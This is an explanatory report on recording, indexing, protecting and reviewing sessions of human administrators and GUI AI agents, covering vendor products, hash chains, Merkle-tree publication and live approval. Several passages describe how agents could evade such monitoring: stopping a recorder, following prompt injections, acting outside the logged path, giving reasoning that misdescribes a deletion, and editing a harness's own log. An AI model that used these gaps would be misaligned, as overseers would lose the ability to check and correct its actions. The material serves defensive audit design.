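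The harness captures screenshots per event, usually when the model makes a request, so they have the same gaps as other per-event capture. The gaps grow longer when the model operates the interface through short programs, as OpenAI recommends. A developer could have the harness save extra screenshots for the audit without sending them to the model.

Developers often give an agent a complete desktop on a virtual machine. Recording software inside it can capture continuous video, process names and file changes, much like a recorder on a target machine. However, an agent with administrator rights there might stop the recorder, either because of a prompt injection or by closing an unfamiliar program while trying to fix something else. Capturing the display from the host, the physical machine underneath, would avoid this as long as the agent had no access to the host. But the host's video would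 lack process names, so an organisation might want both recordings.

If the agent works only in web pages, a browser extension could record each page and its address. An agent that can open the browser's settings could remove the extension, as a person could, so an isolated browser would be safer. Neither would record an agent's work in desktop programs.

Some harnesses control a browser or terminal through software commands instead of imitating a keyboard and mouse. A recorder built to capture keystrokes might then record the results on the screen but not the input. According to a request in Apache Guacamole's issue tracker, recordings of human sessions had a similar gap because they did not include text that a script had sent directly to a terminal.

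A session gateway on the network can record an agent that reaches its desktop through RDP, just as it records a person. If the harness runs on the same machine as the desktop and takes its screenshots locally, there is no remote desktop traffic for a gateway to record. A web proxy, a server that relays web traffic, could still log which sites the agent contacted, but usually not which buttons it pressed. The firewall condition is also harder to meet for an agent, because it may also have a command line or an API key that lets it work outside the recorded session.

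### Keeping the recorder independent

The person or agent being recorded must not control the recorder. The sudo project followed this principle when it began sending recordings to a central server. The firewall rule around a gateway serves the same purpose, but Citrix's default permission for local administrators weakens this separation.

An action trace written by the harness partly meets this principle. If the harness runs outside the desktop and offers the model only a fixed set of actions, the model cannot directly edit the trace. The trace is then better protected from the model than a recorder on a server is from that server's administrator. This protection is lost if the agent can reach the harness's files, for example because both run under the same account on a developer's laptop.

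Even if the model cannot alter the harness, the harness's trace is not fully independent evidence. The same code performs the actions and records them, so one bug could affect both. If the harness logs a click when it sends the command, the trace will include the click even if the desktop never received it. The trace also includes the model's stated reasoning, which may not match what the model did. The developer who writes the harness decides what it logs, and an auditor may be investigating that developer's product.

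A second recorder, on the host or at a gateway, would let a reviewer check the trace against a source that neither the model nor the harness can change. A different team should run it, since separate software offers little independence if the same developer can switch off both recorders. The two recorders also need synchronised clocks, or the reviewer will struggle to match a logged click to the right moment in the video.

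The organisation must also decide what happens when the independent recorder fails. Disconnecting a person mid-task is disruptive, which may be why Bravura Security leaves that setting off by default. An agent is easier to pause, because the harness can hold back the next action until the recorder confirms it is still working. But stopping can also do harm, for example if the agent has moved only half of a company's accounts to a new system, so developers need to choose points where a task can safely pause.

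## How is a session recording made searchable?

In Bravura Security's storage example, an organisation records 100 IT staff for eight hours a day, which adds up to 800 hours every working day. Nobody can watch that much, so vendors index the text in the recordings. A reviewer can search for a word and go to the moment it appeared.

One Identity's gateway, Safeguard for Privileged Sessions, is a useful example because the company documents the limits of its index in some detail. An index contains less than the recording, so an empty search result does not prove that an event didn't happen.

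### Extracting the text

A program called the indexer extracts text from each recording. It can copy the characters in a terminal session directly, but a remote desktop session consists of pictures, so the indexer needs optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns text in an image into searchable characters. According to One Identity's manual for version 6.0.9, the indexer then splits the text into tokens, which are strings of characters without spaces, such as a word, a date or a network address.

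A setting controls how much text is indexed. By default, version 6.0.9 extracts only the commands from terminal sessions and the window titles from graphical ones. If an administrator runs `cat --help`, the index contains that command but not the help text it displays. For the administrator who forwarded the finance director's mail, the default index might contain the title of the settings window but would not contain the outside address she typed into it.

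Full indexing extracts all the text on the screen, but it is slower and needs much more computing power. Indexing a graphical session takes about three times as much memory as indexing a terminal session. An organisation that starts with the default and later needs the full text can have its old recordings re-indexed, though One Identity asks customers to contact its support team to do this.

Even full indexing omits text that appears for less than one second. This matters little for a dialog box, which takes a person about that long to read, but it matters more in a terminal, where long output scrolls past quickly. If an administrator displays a list of 50,000 customers, the index may contain only the last screenful. The recording still contains the whole list, and she may be able to scroll back through the list on her own computer.

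OCR also makes mistakes. One Identity offers three levels of accuracy and uses the middle one by default. Higher levels take longer to process. The software works best when an administrator configures it for a single language, and One Identity cannot guarantee accurate results for Asian characters smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

The product's search matches only whole words by default, so one wrong letter can make it miss a result. In One Identity's example, a search for "example" finds neither "examples" nor "example.com". An investigator looking for the outside email address would need its exact spelling or a more complex query, and could still miss it if the OCR had misread the letter "l" as the digit "1".

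### Why keystrokes are not enough

Keystrokes can be indexed without OCR, but the recorded keys can differ from the command that ran. Suppose an administrator types `rm -r /srv/test`, presses Backspace four times, types `live` and presses Enter. She has deleted `/srv/live`. A search of her keystrokes for `/srv/live` finds nothing, while a search for `/srv/test` returns what looks like a command to delete a folder she never touched.

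Terminal shortcuts cause similar errors. A user can press the up arrow to bring back an earlier command, paste one, or type the first few letters of a file name and let the shell complete it. In a graphical program, the user may not need the keyboard at all, since she can disable an account or delete a database with a few clicks.

One Identity's software therefore tries to identify whole commands and window titles. In the manual for version 8.0, One Identity calls its detection for live monitoring heuristic, meaning that it relies on rules of thumb and can occasionally miss a match. It does not detect a window if the close button in the top right corner is absent or hidden, so it could miss some dialog boxes and partly covered windows.

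Command detection also needs access to the user's input. Organisations can encrypt the input separately from the rest of the recording to protect any passwords in it, but One Identity warns that the indexer then cannot detect commands without the decryption keys. A terminal session indexed under the default setting would then have almost no searchable content, though full indexing would still find commands that appeared on the screen. Giving the indexer the keys restores detection, but it also means one more machine can decrypt the passwords.

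### From a search to a moment in the video

The indexer stores the extracted text in a database as "documents", each of which belongs to a particular time in a recording. In a terminal session, one document covers one second of screen content. In a graphical session, there is one document per screenshot. One Identity, in the manual for version 7.2, describes what happens when a reviewer searches this database:

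1. The search engine finds the documents that contain the search term, ranks them and keeps the top 3,000.
2. It groups the results by session, and then by the period for which the term was on the screen. If "root" was visible from 12 seconds into a session until 1 minute 45 seconds, the reviewer sees a single row.
3. It applies any filters the reviewer has chosen, such as the type of connection.
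4. The reviewer opens a session, selects an event on its timeline and plays the video from there.

Because the search engine discards results before it applies the filters, a reviewer can lose the results she wants. One Identity gives the example of a reviewer who searches for "root" and wants to see only connections over Telnet, an older way of reaching a text terminal that lacks SSH's encryption. The search has 3,100 hits, 3,050 from SSH and 50 from Telnet. The search engine drops the 100 lowest-ranked hits, which happen to include all the Telnet ones. When the reviewer filters for Telnet, she sees no results and could conclude that nobody had used Telnet.

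Ranking suits a web search, where people want only a few good results, but an auditor often needs every result, and the lowest-ranked one may be the most important. Customers cannot change how One Identity's product ranks documents.

The limit also applies to documents rather than sessions. At one document per second, a terminal that displayed the word "root" for 50 minutes could fill all 3,000 places by itself. Administrators' terminals often display that word at the start of every line, so a few long, ordinary sessions might crowd out a short, suspicious one.

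One Identity recommends searching a shorter period. If a search has fewer than 3,000 hits, the reviewer can be sure that the search engine has not dropped any. Someone with access to the appliance's command line can also raise the limit, for example to 4,500, and check whether more results appear. That person then has to look up the matching recordings in another database by hand, which is probably too laborious for routine reviews.

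A search can also miss recordings for administrative reasons. Large organisations may run several gateways and search them all from one place. According to One Identity (2024), this central search does not include sessions that a gateway recorded before it joined the group. Anyone investigating an old incident would have to know when each gateway joined and search the earlier recordings separately.

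Once a reviewer has found the right session, products differ in how precisely they let her jump to the right moment. One Identity's version 8.0 software lets her skip from one event to the next, enter a time, or send a colleague a link to a particular point in the video. Delinea groups SSH keystrokes into one-minute segments, so in a session shorter than a minute, jumping to a keystroke leads only to the beginning. Citrix's player shows logged events as dots along the bottom and lets a reviewer search for them by type or by part of their text.

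### The list of "interesting events"

A reviewer who doesn't know what to search for can start with the "interesting events" that One Identity's software displays for each session. In version 7.2, the list of these events is built in and customers cannot change it. One Identity's examples for terminal sessions include `sudo` and `su`, which let a user act with another account's powers; `chmod`, which changes who may use a file; and `adduser`, `shutdown` and `ssh`. Its examples for graphical sessions are window titles such as Control Panel, Server Manager, PowerShell and Security Settings.

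These events are reasonable signs that someone is administering a computer, but that is these users' job, so many harmless sessions will contain several of them. The list is also a poor guide to damage done inside business software. None of the published examples would flag a new mail-forwarding rule or a change to a supplier's bank details, because neither involves a special command or a Windows control panel.

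Organisations can partly make up for this by writing their own live monitoring rules, which detect chosen words in commands, window titles or, in terminal sessions, any text on the screen. A match can appear as an alert when someone later reviews the session. Unlike the ordinary search, these rules match parts of words. One Identity gives the example of a rule for `conf` that also matches `reconfigure`. The rules also make connections about five times slower, so an organisation would probably use them only on its most sensitive systems. One Identity also sells an add-on that gives each session a risk score, which is closer to automated review than to search.

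### Indexing what an agent typed and clicked

Much of this extraction is unnecessary for a GUI agent. When the model outputs a command to type an email address, the harness receives the whole address as text and can index it directly, without using OCR or reconstructing the address from keystrokes and corrections.

The text the agent sent may still differ from the text the program received. The address may have ended up in a search field because the wrong box was active, or a form may have completed or shortened it. The index should therefore also include the field's contents after the agent typed.

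If an agent operates the interface by writing short programs, the harness would have to log each action as the program runs. A program might loop through a list of 200 employees and type each name. If the harness logs only the program, the index may contain a single instruction to type "name" and none of the 200 names.

Clicks are harder to index than typing because they are recorded as coordinates, which contain no words a reviewer would search for. Just before each click, the harness needs to identify the element under the pointer and store its label with the click, since the click may close the window. If the harness shrank the screenshot before sending it to the model, it must also convert the model's coordinates back to those of the full-sized screen.

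One Identity already indexes some web traffic in a way that would help with this. According to the version 8.0 manual, a separate indexer works from a page's code and can extract the attributes of its elements, such as names, identifiers, titles and values. A button with the title "Delete user" would appear in the index as `title=Delete_user`. The indexer also stores the fields of forms the user submits, and customers can exclude fields with names like "password".

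However, this indexer extracts only what was on the page and what the user submitted, so it cannot identify which button someone clicked. An earlier edition of One Identity's manual also lists web traffic among the sessions for which screenshots are unavailable. An agent's harness could combine the two sources by storing each click with the screenshot and the attributes of the clicked element.

For desktop programs, the harness can often get labels from the accessibility information that operating systems provide for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. This information is sometimes missing or wrong. If the agent works through a remote desktop, the harness may have only a picture of the screen and must then use OCR on the area around the click. OCR cannot label a dustbin icon that has no text beside it. An image-recognition model could suggest a label, but the index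 should mark these as guesses.

A label is often not enough by itself. A reviewer who finds that an agent clicked "OK" needs to know what the agent agreed to, so the index must also include the window's title and the text around the button.

### Indexing what an agent saw and wrote

Text on the screen is particularly important with agents because it can change what they do. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them. A reviewer who knows the wording of one attack will want to find every session in which an agent encountered it, so the index has to keep the text an agent read separate from the text it typed. Some harnesses also send the model text from a page's code, which may never appear on the screen, so the index should include that text too.

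One Identity's one-second rule would be more of a problem with agents than with people. A short program can open a customer's record, copy it and close it in a fraction of a second. A gateway might record the picture, but the indexer would not extract the words. Running OCR on every screenshot the harness takes would avoid the rule, but would still miss text that appeared only between screenshots.

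If the harness stores the model's stated reasoning, reviewers can search that too. When an agent writes that it will "set up forwarding as requested", a search for "forwarding" finds the step even if the button was labelled "Save". But the reasoning is the agent's own account. The "request" may have come from a sentence in an email rather than the employee, and a search for "delete" would miss a deletion that the agent described as "tidying up".

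The index should keep the agent's reasoning in a separate field from its actions, so that a reviewer could search for steps in which the agent clicked a button labelled "Delete" but did not mention deleting anything in its reasoning. This search would produce some false alarms, for instance when the agent wrote that it would "remove the duplicate", but it might be a good way to choose which sessions to examine first.

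### The fields a reviewer would need

Structured records let a search tool filter steps before ranking them. If every step has a field for the type of action, the tool can select all the deletions and then search among them, which can prevent the mistake in the Telnet example. An agent can repeat a task thousands of times and fill the top results with nearly identical steps, so the tool should also show the total number of matches to let a reviewer know when she is seeing only some of them.

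Organisations would also need an editable list of interesting events suited to business software. The actions that FedRAMP specifies for its non-repudiation control (adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data) would be a sensible start. The harness could match these actions against the labels of the elements the agent clicked.

The index must also show that an agent was at work and who sent it. One Identity's username field contains the name used to log in to the gateway or, if there is none, the name used on the server. If an agent works under an employee's login, both names would identify the employee. The company's analytics add-on can tag sessions that appear automated, and reviewers can search for the tag, but an organisation shouldn't have to rely on such detection to find its own agents' sessions, because the harness can supply the agent's identity directly.

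A reviewer of agent sessions would need at least these fields:

| Field | Where it comes from | What a reviewer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Session, task and step numbers | Harness | Everything the agent did for one request, even across several logins |
| Agent, account and the person who set the task | Harness and PAM system | All the work agents did under one employee's login |
| Original request | Harness | Actions that nobody asked for |
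| Time and position in the video | Harness and independent recorder | The moment just before an account disappeared |
| Type of action | Harness | Every step in which the agent typed or dragged something |
| Text entered, with passwords masked | Harness | An outside email address |
| Label and identifier of the element clicked | Page code, accessibility information or OCR | Clicks on "Delete" or "Approve" |
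| Window title and web address | Browser or operating system | All the steps taken in one admin panel |
| Text the agent received | OCR and any page text sent to the model | A known prompt injection, or a warning the agent ignored |
| Result, including the screen afterwards | Harness and OCR | Steps that failed although the agent carried on |
| Stated reasoning | Model's output, stored by the harness | Steps where the explanation does not match the action |

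## How are recordings protected against alteration and unauthorised viewing?

A reviewer who finds the forwarding rule in a recording needs to know that nobody has changed the file since the session. The administrator has a reason to change it, and she can do so if her job includes running the storage. The recording may also contain customers' details and passwords, so the organisation has to control who can open it.

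Vendors offer protections against alteration and unauthorised viewing, but customers often have to switch them on. Citrix's *Session Recording 2503*, the manual for a recent version of its Windows recorder, treats digital signing and encryption as optional. Signing is off by default in an older Citrix release, according to its instructions.

### Signatures and timestamps

Most of these protections use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

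To sign a recording, the recorder calculates the recording's fingerprint and signs that with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone who had the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show when they signed it or whether the contents were accurate.

The private key therefore needs as much protection as the recordings. To turn on signing in One Identity's Safeguard 7.5.1, customers upload the private key to the gateway. An intruder who took control of the gateway might be able to change a recording and sign it again. Okta's gateway generates new signing keys roughly every 24 hours, which should limit how many recordings a thief could forge with one stolen key.

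A trusted timestamp adds a date, and Safeguard can create timestamps itself or request them from an outside authority. Under the usual standard, RFC 3161, the recorder sends the authority a fingerprint and receives a signed statement of the time. Entrust's *Timestamping Authority integration report*, documentation for one such service, describes the result as a guarantee that the data existed at a given time. The timestamp also lets people verify a signature after the signer's certificate has expired, which is useful for recordings kept for years.

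A timestamp cannot show that a recording was genuine when the authority received its fingerprint. If someone forged a recording on Monday and requested a timestamp on Tuesday, the timestamp would be valid. An outside authority does prevent the forger from backdating the recording to the previous week. With Safeguard's built-in service, someone who controlled the gateway and its clock might be able to backdate it.

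### How many actions can lie unsealed

Safeguard signs a recording at regular intervals during the session. Customers can set the interval from 10 to 100,000 seconds, and the same setting applies to timestamps. Nobody could detect a change made to the most recent part of the recording before the next signature.

The number of actions at risk is roughly the interval divided by the average time between actions. An agent might take one action per second, but real agents can be slower. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days when it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is one action every 24.5 seconds on average.

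| Signing interval | Unsealed actions at one per second | Unsealed actions at one per 24.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | About 147 |
| 100,000 seconds (nearly 28 hours) | 100,000 | About 4,070 |

At the longest interval, almost a quarter of the record of the Hugging Face attack could have been not yet sealed at one time. These figures are averages, and agents work in bursts, so the share could be much higher during a burst.

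Shorter intervals help, but an agent can delete an account in well under ten seconds. *HardLog*, a paper on protecting system logs, proposes securing the log entry for a rare, security-critical event before allowing the event to happen, and securing ordinary entries after a very short delay. A harness could likewise seal the record of a click on "Delete" before performing the click.

### A hash chain with three records

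A hash chain links records so that changing one later breaks the chain. halo-record, an open-source recorder for AI agents, calculates each record's fingerprint from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. The first record uses 64 zeros in place of a previous fingerprint.

Here is a chain for the administrator's session, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

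| Record | Action | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the director's mailbox | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Forwarded mail to an outside address | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Logged out | b40a | 19d3 |

Suppose the administrator wants record 2 to show an internal address:

1. She edits the address. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint of record 2 now gets 5f82 instead of b40a, so the check fails.
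2. She replaces b40a with 5f82 in record 2. That record now passes, but record 3 still gives b40a as the previous fingerprint.
3. She corrects record 3 as well, which changes its own fingerprint from 19d3 to e6c7. Every check now passes.

The third step takes a computer almost no time, even with millions of records. The chain protects the session only if someone outside her control has kept a copy of 19d3, or if rebuilding the chain requires a key she doesn't have.

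*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recorder for agents, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted them for computers that an attacker might take over. In their design, the computer changes the key that protects the log after each entry and erases the old one. An intruder therefore cannot forge entries made before the break-in, but can still write false ones afterwards.

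### Write-once and separate storage

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record before its retention period ends. If the hardware enforces this, it stops even the storage administrator. An investigator then knows that the file has not changed since it was stored, but she still has to ask what could have happened to it before then.

How well a recording is protected depends on how long it stays on the machine that made it. In the asynchronous mode of Teleport, a remote access product, the recorder writes to the local disk and uploads the recording when the session ends. Teleport warns that this leaves a greater chance of tampering or deletion. In synchronous mode, the recorder sends each event to a central service as it happens, so an administrator has very little time to interfere.

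Storing recordings on a separate system helps only if different people run that system. Citrix recommends giving different administrator roles to different people and preventing ordinary users from becoming administrators of the machines they use. It also recommends restricting which computers can send data to the recording server. Otherwise, someone might be able to submit a fabricated recording, which the server could then store and sign as genuine. An optional NIST control, reproduced by FedRAMP, calls for storing audit records on a component that runs a different operating system, so that a flaw in one operating system does not necessarily expose both components.

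Organisations should also recheck old recordings. HashiCorp's *Session recording recovery*, documentation for the PAM product Boundary, explains that the software verifies a recording when it enters remote storage but does not keep checking it there. If someone changes the file later, Boundary may still list it as available. The organisation might discover the problem only when an investigator tries to play the recording.

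### When the recorder fails

An administrator who cannot alter a recording might try to stop it from being made. *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording*, an article by Boundary's vendor, HashiCorp, warns that a recorder becomes a target if someone can bypass it by crashing a service or filling a disk.

Products differ in what they do when recording fails or disk space runs short. Teleport's synchronous mode ends a session if it cannot record an event. One Identity's Safeguard disconnects everyone when disk use exceeds a limit that customers can set, 80% by default. Boundary stops sending new sessions to a recorder that is short of space. For sessions in progress, it reserves enough disk space to write the final signatures and close the file properly.

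Disconnecting people when the recorder fails helps prevent them from sabotaging it to work unobserved. But it also lets someone who wants to cause disruption lock out every administrator, possibly during an emergency. It works only for failures that the software detects, so a session will continue if the recorder keeps running but captures a blank picture.

An incomplete recording can be hard to interpret. Boundary tries to repair SSH recordings but not RDP recordings after a crash, and it reports specific errors for files it cannot verify. A missing signature file might mean that the recorder crashed or that someone deleted the file. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the server's own logs, to tell which.

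### Controlling who can open a recording

Encryption keeps a recording private even if someone copies the file. Safeguard can encrypt each recording with one key, with several keys that each open it, or with two keys that are both needed to open it. The last option is a form of four-eyes authorization. For example, if an organisation gives one key to the security team and the other to the staff council, neither can watch an employee's session alone.

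If the organisation loses one of the two keys, it cannot open the recording with the other. One Identity allows up to eight certificate pairs for each policy, and any complete pair opens the recording, so an organisation can keep a spare pair in a safe. Both private keys must be on the computer that plays the recording, so the organisation should make sure that the first person does not keep a copy of the second person's key afterwards.

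Safeguard needs only the public keys to encrypt recordings. An intruder who takes over the gateway therefore cannot read old recordings using the keys stored there, although she could watch new sessions as they pass through. If the organisation also gives the gateway the private keys so that it can index recordings, the intruder could read the old ones too.

Typed passwords need extra protection. One Identity cautions that when a user logs in through the Windows login screen over RDP, her password is visible in the recording. Encrypting the input separately hides the password from anyone who has only the keys for the screen recording. In the strictest arrangement, a reviewer needs two keys to see the screen and two more to see what the user typed.

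Masking hides passwords from people who are allowed to watch recordings. BeyondTrust's *Sessions*, documentation for its Password Safe product, describes masks that compare SSH keystrokes with a pattern during recording and show the reviewer asterisks in place of any match. Someone must write a suitable pattern in advance, and a user who mistypes her password and corrects it might produce keystrokes that do not match. A mask could also hide something a reviewer needs to see, such as a command. BeyondTrust therefore logs the creation, change or deletion of any mask.

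Citrix's recorder captures whatever is on the screen, however sensitive, so Citrix advises organisations to make sure that login details do not appear in their applications. Citrix also encrypts recordings that a reviewer downloads, so that another user or computer cannot play them. This protection is on by default, according to Citrix's *Enable or disable playback protection* (2026). Encryption cannot stop an authorised reviewer from photographing the screen.

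### A genuine recording can still mislead

None of these mechanisms shows that the recorder captured everything. Citrix lists a known issue in which its recorder misses file transfers between the remote machine's disk and a disk on the user's own computer. If an administrator copied a customer database this way, the recording could omit the transfer and still carry a valid signature and timestamp.

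Recording policies can leave gaps. If a Citrix policy covers only Outlook and the user opens Word first, the software does not record Outlook when the user opens it later in the same session. An administrator who knew this could read a director's mail without being recorded.

A complete recording can also mislead. Teleport's terminal recordings show what the user saw. Teleport acknowledges that users can conceal commands by encoding them or by running them from a script, whose name may be all a reviewer sees. The signature would confirm what appeared on the screen, but not what the computer was doing.

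Protection against alteration affects how far a recording can be relied on in a dispute. Citrix states that its product "isn't designed for the evidence collection for legal proceedings", and adds that organisations can combine recordings with other techniques, such as conventional video and tools for searching text evidence. HashiCorp makes a more commercial argument, warning that without a verified, signed recording, a company may lack "legally defensible proof" against an employee who denies running a command.

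These statements are compatible, since a missing signature can weaken a recording even if a valid one would not be enough to win a case. Citrix's statement does not mean that a court would reject its recordings. An employer relying on a recording would be safer with other evidence of the same act, such as the mail server's log and a record of who held the account at the time.

### Who could alter an agent's record

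Privileged access management (PAM) tools protect recordings mainly from tampering by the person recorded. A recording of an agent could be altered by the model, but the company that operates the agent and the vendor that supplies the harness might also want to change it. The company could be sued over what the agent did, and the vendor could lose customers.

| Who might alter the record | How they could do it | What would stop or expose it |
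|---|---|---|
| A human administrator | Editing files in storage that she manages | Write-once storage, or storage that other people run |
| The AI model | Editing the harness's log, if it can reach the files | Running the harness under a separate account or on another machine |
| The agent's operator | Deleting records and rebuilding the hash chain | A fingerprint of the original chain, kept by an outsider |
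| The harness's vendor | Changing the code so that it does not log some actions | A record from a system that the vendor does not control |

Better storage within the operator's own company does not protect against a dishonest operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for logging agents' communications, notes that an append-only log in the operator's own systems can make tampering evident but still requires others to trust the operator. That may be acceptable for an internal investigation of one employee's agent, but it is a poor arrangement when a customer asks the operator what the agent did with her data.

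### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder designed for disputes in which neither side trusts the other's systems. For each step, it stores the action the model proposed, any checks or human approval, what ran, and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may prohibit customers from logging it. Reviewers would therefore be unable to compare that reasoning with the agent's actions.

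The recorder first links the events in a hash chain. It then combines the fingerprints of, say, 100 events in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one fingerprint remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets someone prove that one event belongs to the batch by supplying about seven other fingerprints, without revealing the other 99 events.

Each batch also includes the result for the previous batch. If M is the final fingerprint of batch t's tree and H is the hash function, the recorder calculates:

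R(t) = H(M(t) followed by R(t−1))

The scheme publishes only R(t), a value computed from a batch of events, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. If the operator later alters an event, its batch will no longer produce the published value.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often each version detected the change.

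| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone revealed no changes to the final event because no later record referred to it. The 90% figure also overstates the chain's protection, since an attacker who rebuilt the rest of the chain, as in the three-record example, would have escaped detection every time. Only publication exposed an operator who kept two internally consistent histories, one for each audience.

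The overhead was low. Recording an event took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, compared with 20 millionths of a second and 272 bytes for plain logging. Preparing a batch for publication took about 30 thousandths of a second, once every 100 events. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower price, publishing fingerprints for the whole Hugging Face attack would have cost about 40 cents.

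Those figures come mostly from simulated tool calls, such as database queries and shell commands. The simulation included no screenshots, which would take much more storage and some extra time to fingerprint. The dollar amounts also depend on assumed network prices. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their design against cheaper alternatives. They accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, but see a case for a blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance on someone neutral to hold the fingerprints.

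To protect privacy, the recorder can also encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator could give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But an auditor who obtained the key for a whole batch could open everything in it. Destroying that key would make the batch unreadable, which might help an organisation that has to delete personal data. The paper leaves open whether this would satisfy European privacy law.

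If the organisation loses the stored events, the published fingerprints will show that a log existed but not what was in it. An operator could also delay publication to gain time to alter the events. When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and its actions remain unpublished until the connection returns. Most importantly, the recorder cannot capture an action that bypasses it.

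### Halo-record and the missing action

Halo-record addresses a narrower problem, in which a vendor's agent handles a customer's data and the customer wants to check what the agent did. The vendor runs the recorder, and anyone can verify the resulting chain of records without a secret key. A witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint, and it must be outside the vendor's control for the customer to rely on it. If the vendor deletes a day of unfavourable records and rebuilds the chain, the new chain will not match what the witness stored.

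The software stores a fingerprint and a summary of an action's arguments instead of the raw text, and it removes common kinds of secrets and personal data from the summary. This protects customers, but it also limits investigators. An investigator might be able to confirm an email address she already suspects, but she would have to find an unknown one in a screen recording or another log.

Halo-record's page gives no speed measurements. For a similar design, *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but still handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, which is far faster than a GUI agent chooses its clicks. According to Zorz, halo-record's adopters are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

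Its documentation is only partly right to present the witness as the way to prove that the log is complete. If the witness has counted 500 records and the vendor later deletes ten, the count will expose the deletion, but records that the recorder never wrote will go unnoticed because they were never counted.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) formally proves that no signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint on the operator's own entries can establish that every action followed the rules if the operator could omit a forbidden action without changing any independent record. In an invented example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

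Zhao also reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. For an agent that administers a mail system, the mail server's log could provide this check, as long as neither the agent nor its operator could edit it.

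## Who reviews recorded administrator sessions, and how?

Even a well-protected recording reveals misconduct only if someone examines it. An organisation can check an administrator's session before it starts, while it is running or after it ends. Checks before or during the session can prevent damage, but a second person has to be available at the time. Checks afterwards are easier to schedule but can only limit or explain damage already done.

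### Approval before the session

Four-eyes authorization requires a second person to approve a session before it begins. One Identity calls this person the authorizer, and its gateway handles the approval as follows:

1. The administrator opens a connection to a server, and the gateway pauses it.
2. The authorizer logs in to the gateway's web page and finds the connection in a list of those waiting.
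3. The authorizer accepts it, rejects it, or accepts it and starts watching. The gateway asks for a reason and stores it with the other details of the connection.
4. The administrator logs in to the server and starts work.

Approval can also apply to one part of a session. An organisation could let administrators open a remote desktop freely but require approval before they connect their own disks to it, since a connected disk would let them copy files. When an administrator requests a disk connection, the whole session connection freezes until the authorizer responds or the request times out. One Identity warns that the desktop may meanwhile stay visible but not react to clicks.

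The authorizer has to decide without knowing what the administrator will do. The administrator who forwarded the finance director's mail could have asked for access to fix a fault, and a careful authorizer would probably have agreed.

Two optional settings are meant to prevent administrators from approving their own sessions. One requires the administrator and the authorizer to have different usernames, and the other requires different network addresses. An administrator with two accounts and two computers could still approve their own session. The gateway's built-in "admin" user can authorize and view every connection, so an organisation should have somebody else check how people use that account.

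### Watching live

One Identity's gateway can stream a session to the authorizer or to a separate auditor, who can end it at any time. If the organisation encrypts its recordings, the viewer also needs the decryption keys.

Teleport's *Joining Sessions* describes a stricter arrangement for SSH and for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. An organisation can require a moderator, who watches the session and can end it. The session does not start until the moderator joins. If the moderator leaves, Teleport ends the session by default, but the organisation can choose to pause it instead. File transfers need separate approval. An organisation that links several Teleport clusters has to set the rule in each one, or administrators may be able to work without a moderator in the clusters that lack it.

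Teleport can also check that the moderator is still present. If the organisation requires multi-factor authentication for each session, Teleport prompts moderators to use their authentication device every 30 seconds and disconnects them after 60 seconds without a response. A three-hour session would involve 360 prompts. Responding shows that the moderator is at the desk, but she could respond without watching the session.

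Watching a session live takes a second person as long as the session itself, so most organisations could do it only for rare and dangerous work, such as changes to a payment system.

### Alerts and risk scores

Software can monitor the sessions that nobody is watching. When a One Identity live monitoring rule finds a match, for example, the session's timeline shows the time and a screenshot. Delinea's product page *Audit and Analyze Sessions in Seconds* lists nine kinds of activity that the company's software detects, including disabled firewalls, hidden new users and abnormal deletions. Neither these nor One Identity's "interesting events" clearly cover a new mail-forwarding rule.

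People still have to examine the alerts. Analysts who monitor network alerts do similar work. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes that work as tedious and monotonous, and reports that most of the alerts are false positives. Adding rules to catch more misconduct may therefore make it harder for analysts to notice the alerts that matter.

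Risk scoring compares each session with the same user's earlier behaviour, including her typing and mouse movements. In One Identity's add-on, several algorithms score the session separately, and the software combines their results into one number from 0 to 100. One Identity documents three bands:

| Score | Meaning | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | Unusual behaviour | Red |
| 70 to 79 | Behaviour that might need further analysis and attention | Amber |
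| 0 to 69 | Normal behaviour | Grey |

The software updates scores during a session, so a reviewer can search for sessions that score above 80 and open one that is still running. She also sees a one-sentence verdict for each algorithm.

A high score means the session was unusual for that person, not necessarily harmful. An administrator who gets up at 3 am to repair a server might score 90. Another who has copied customer records every Friday for a year might score 20, because the copying is part of her normal pattern. The manual gives no error rates for the bands, so a buyer cannot tell how much misconduct would score below 70.

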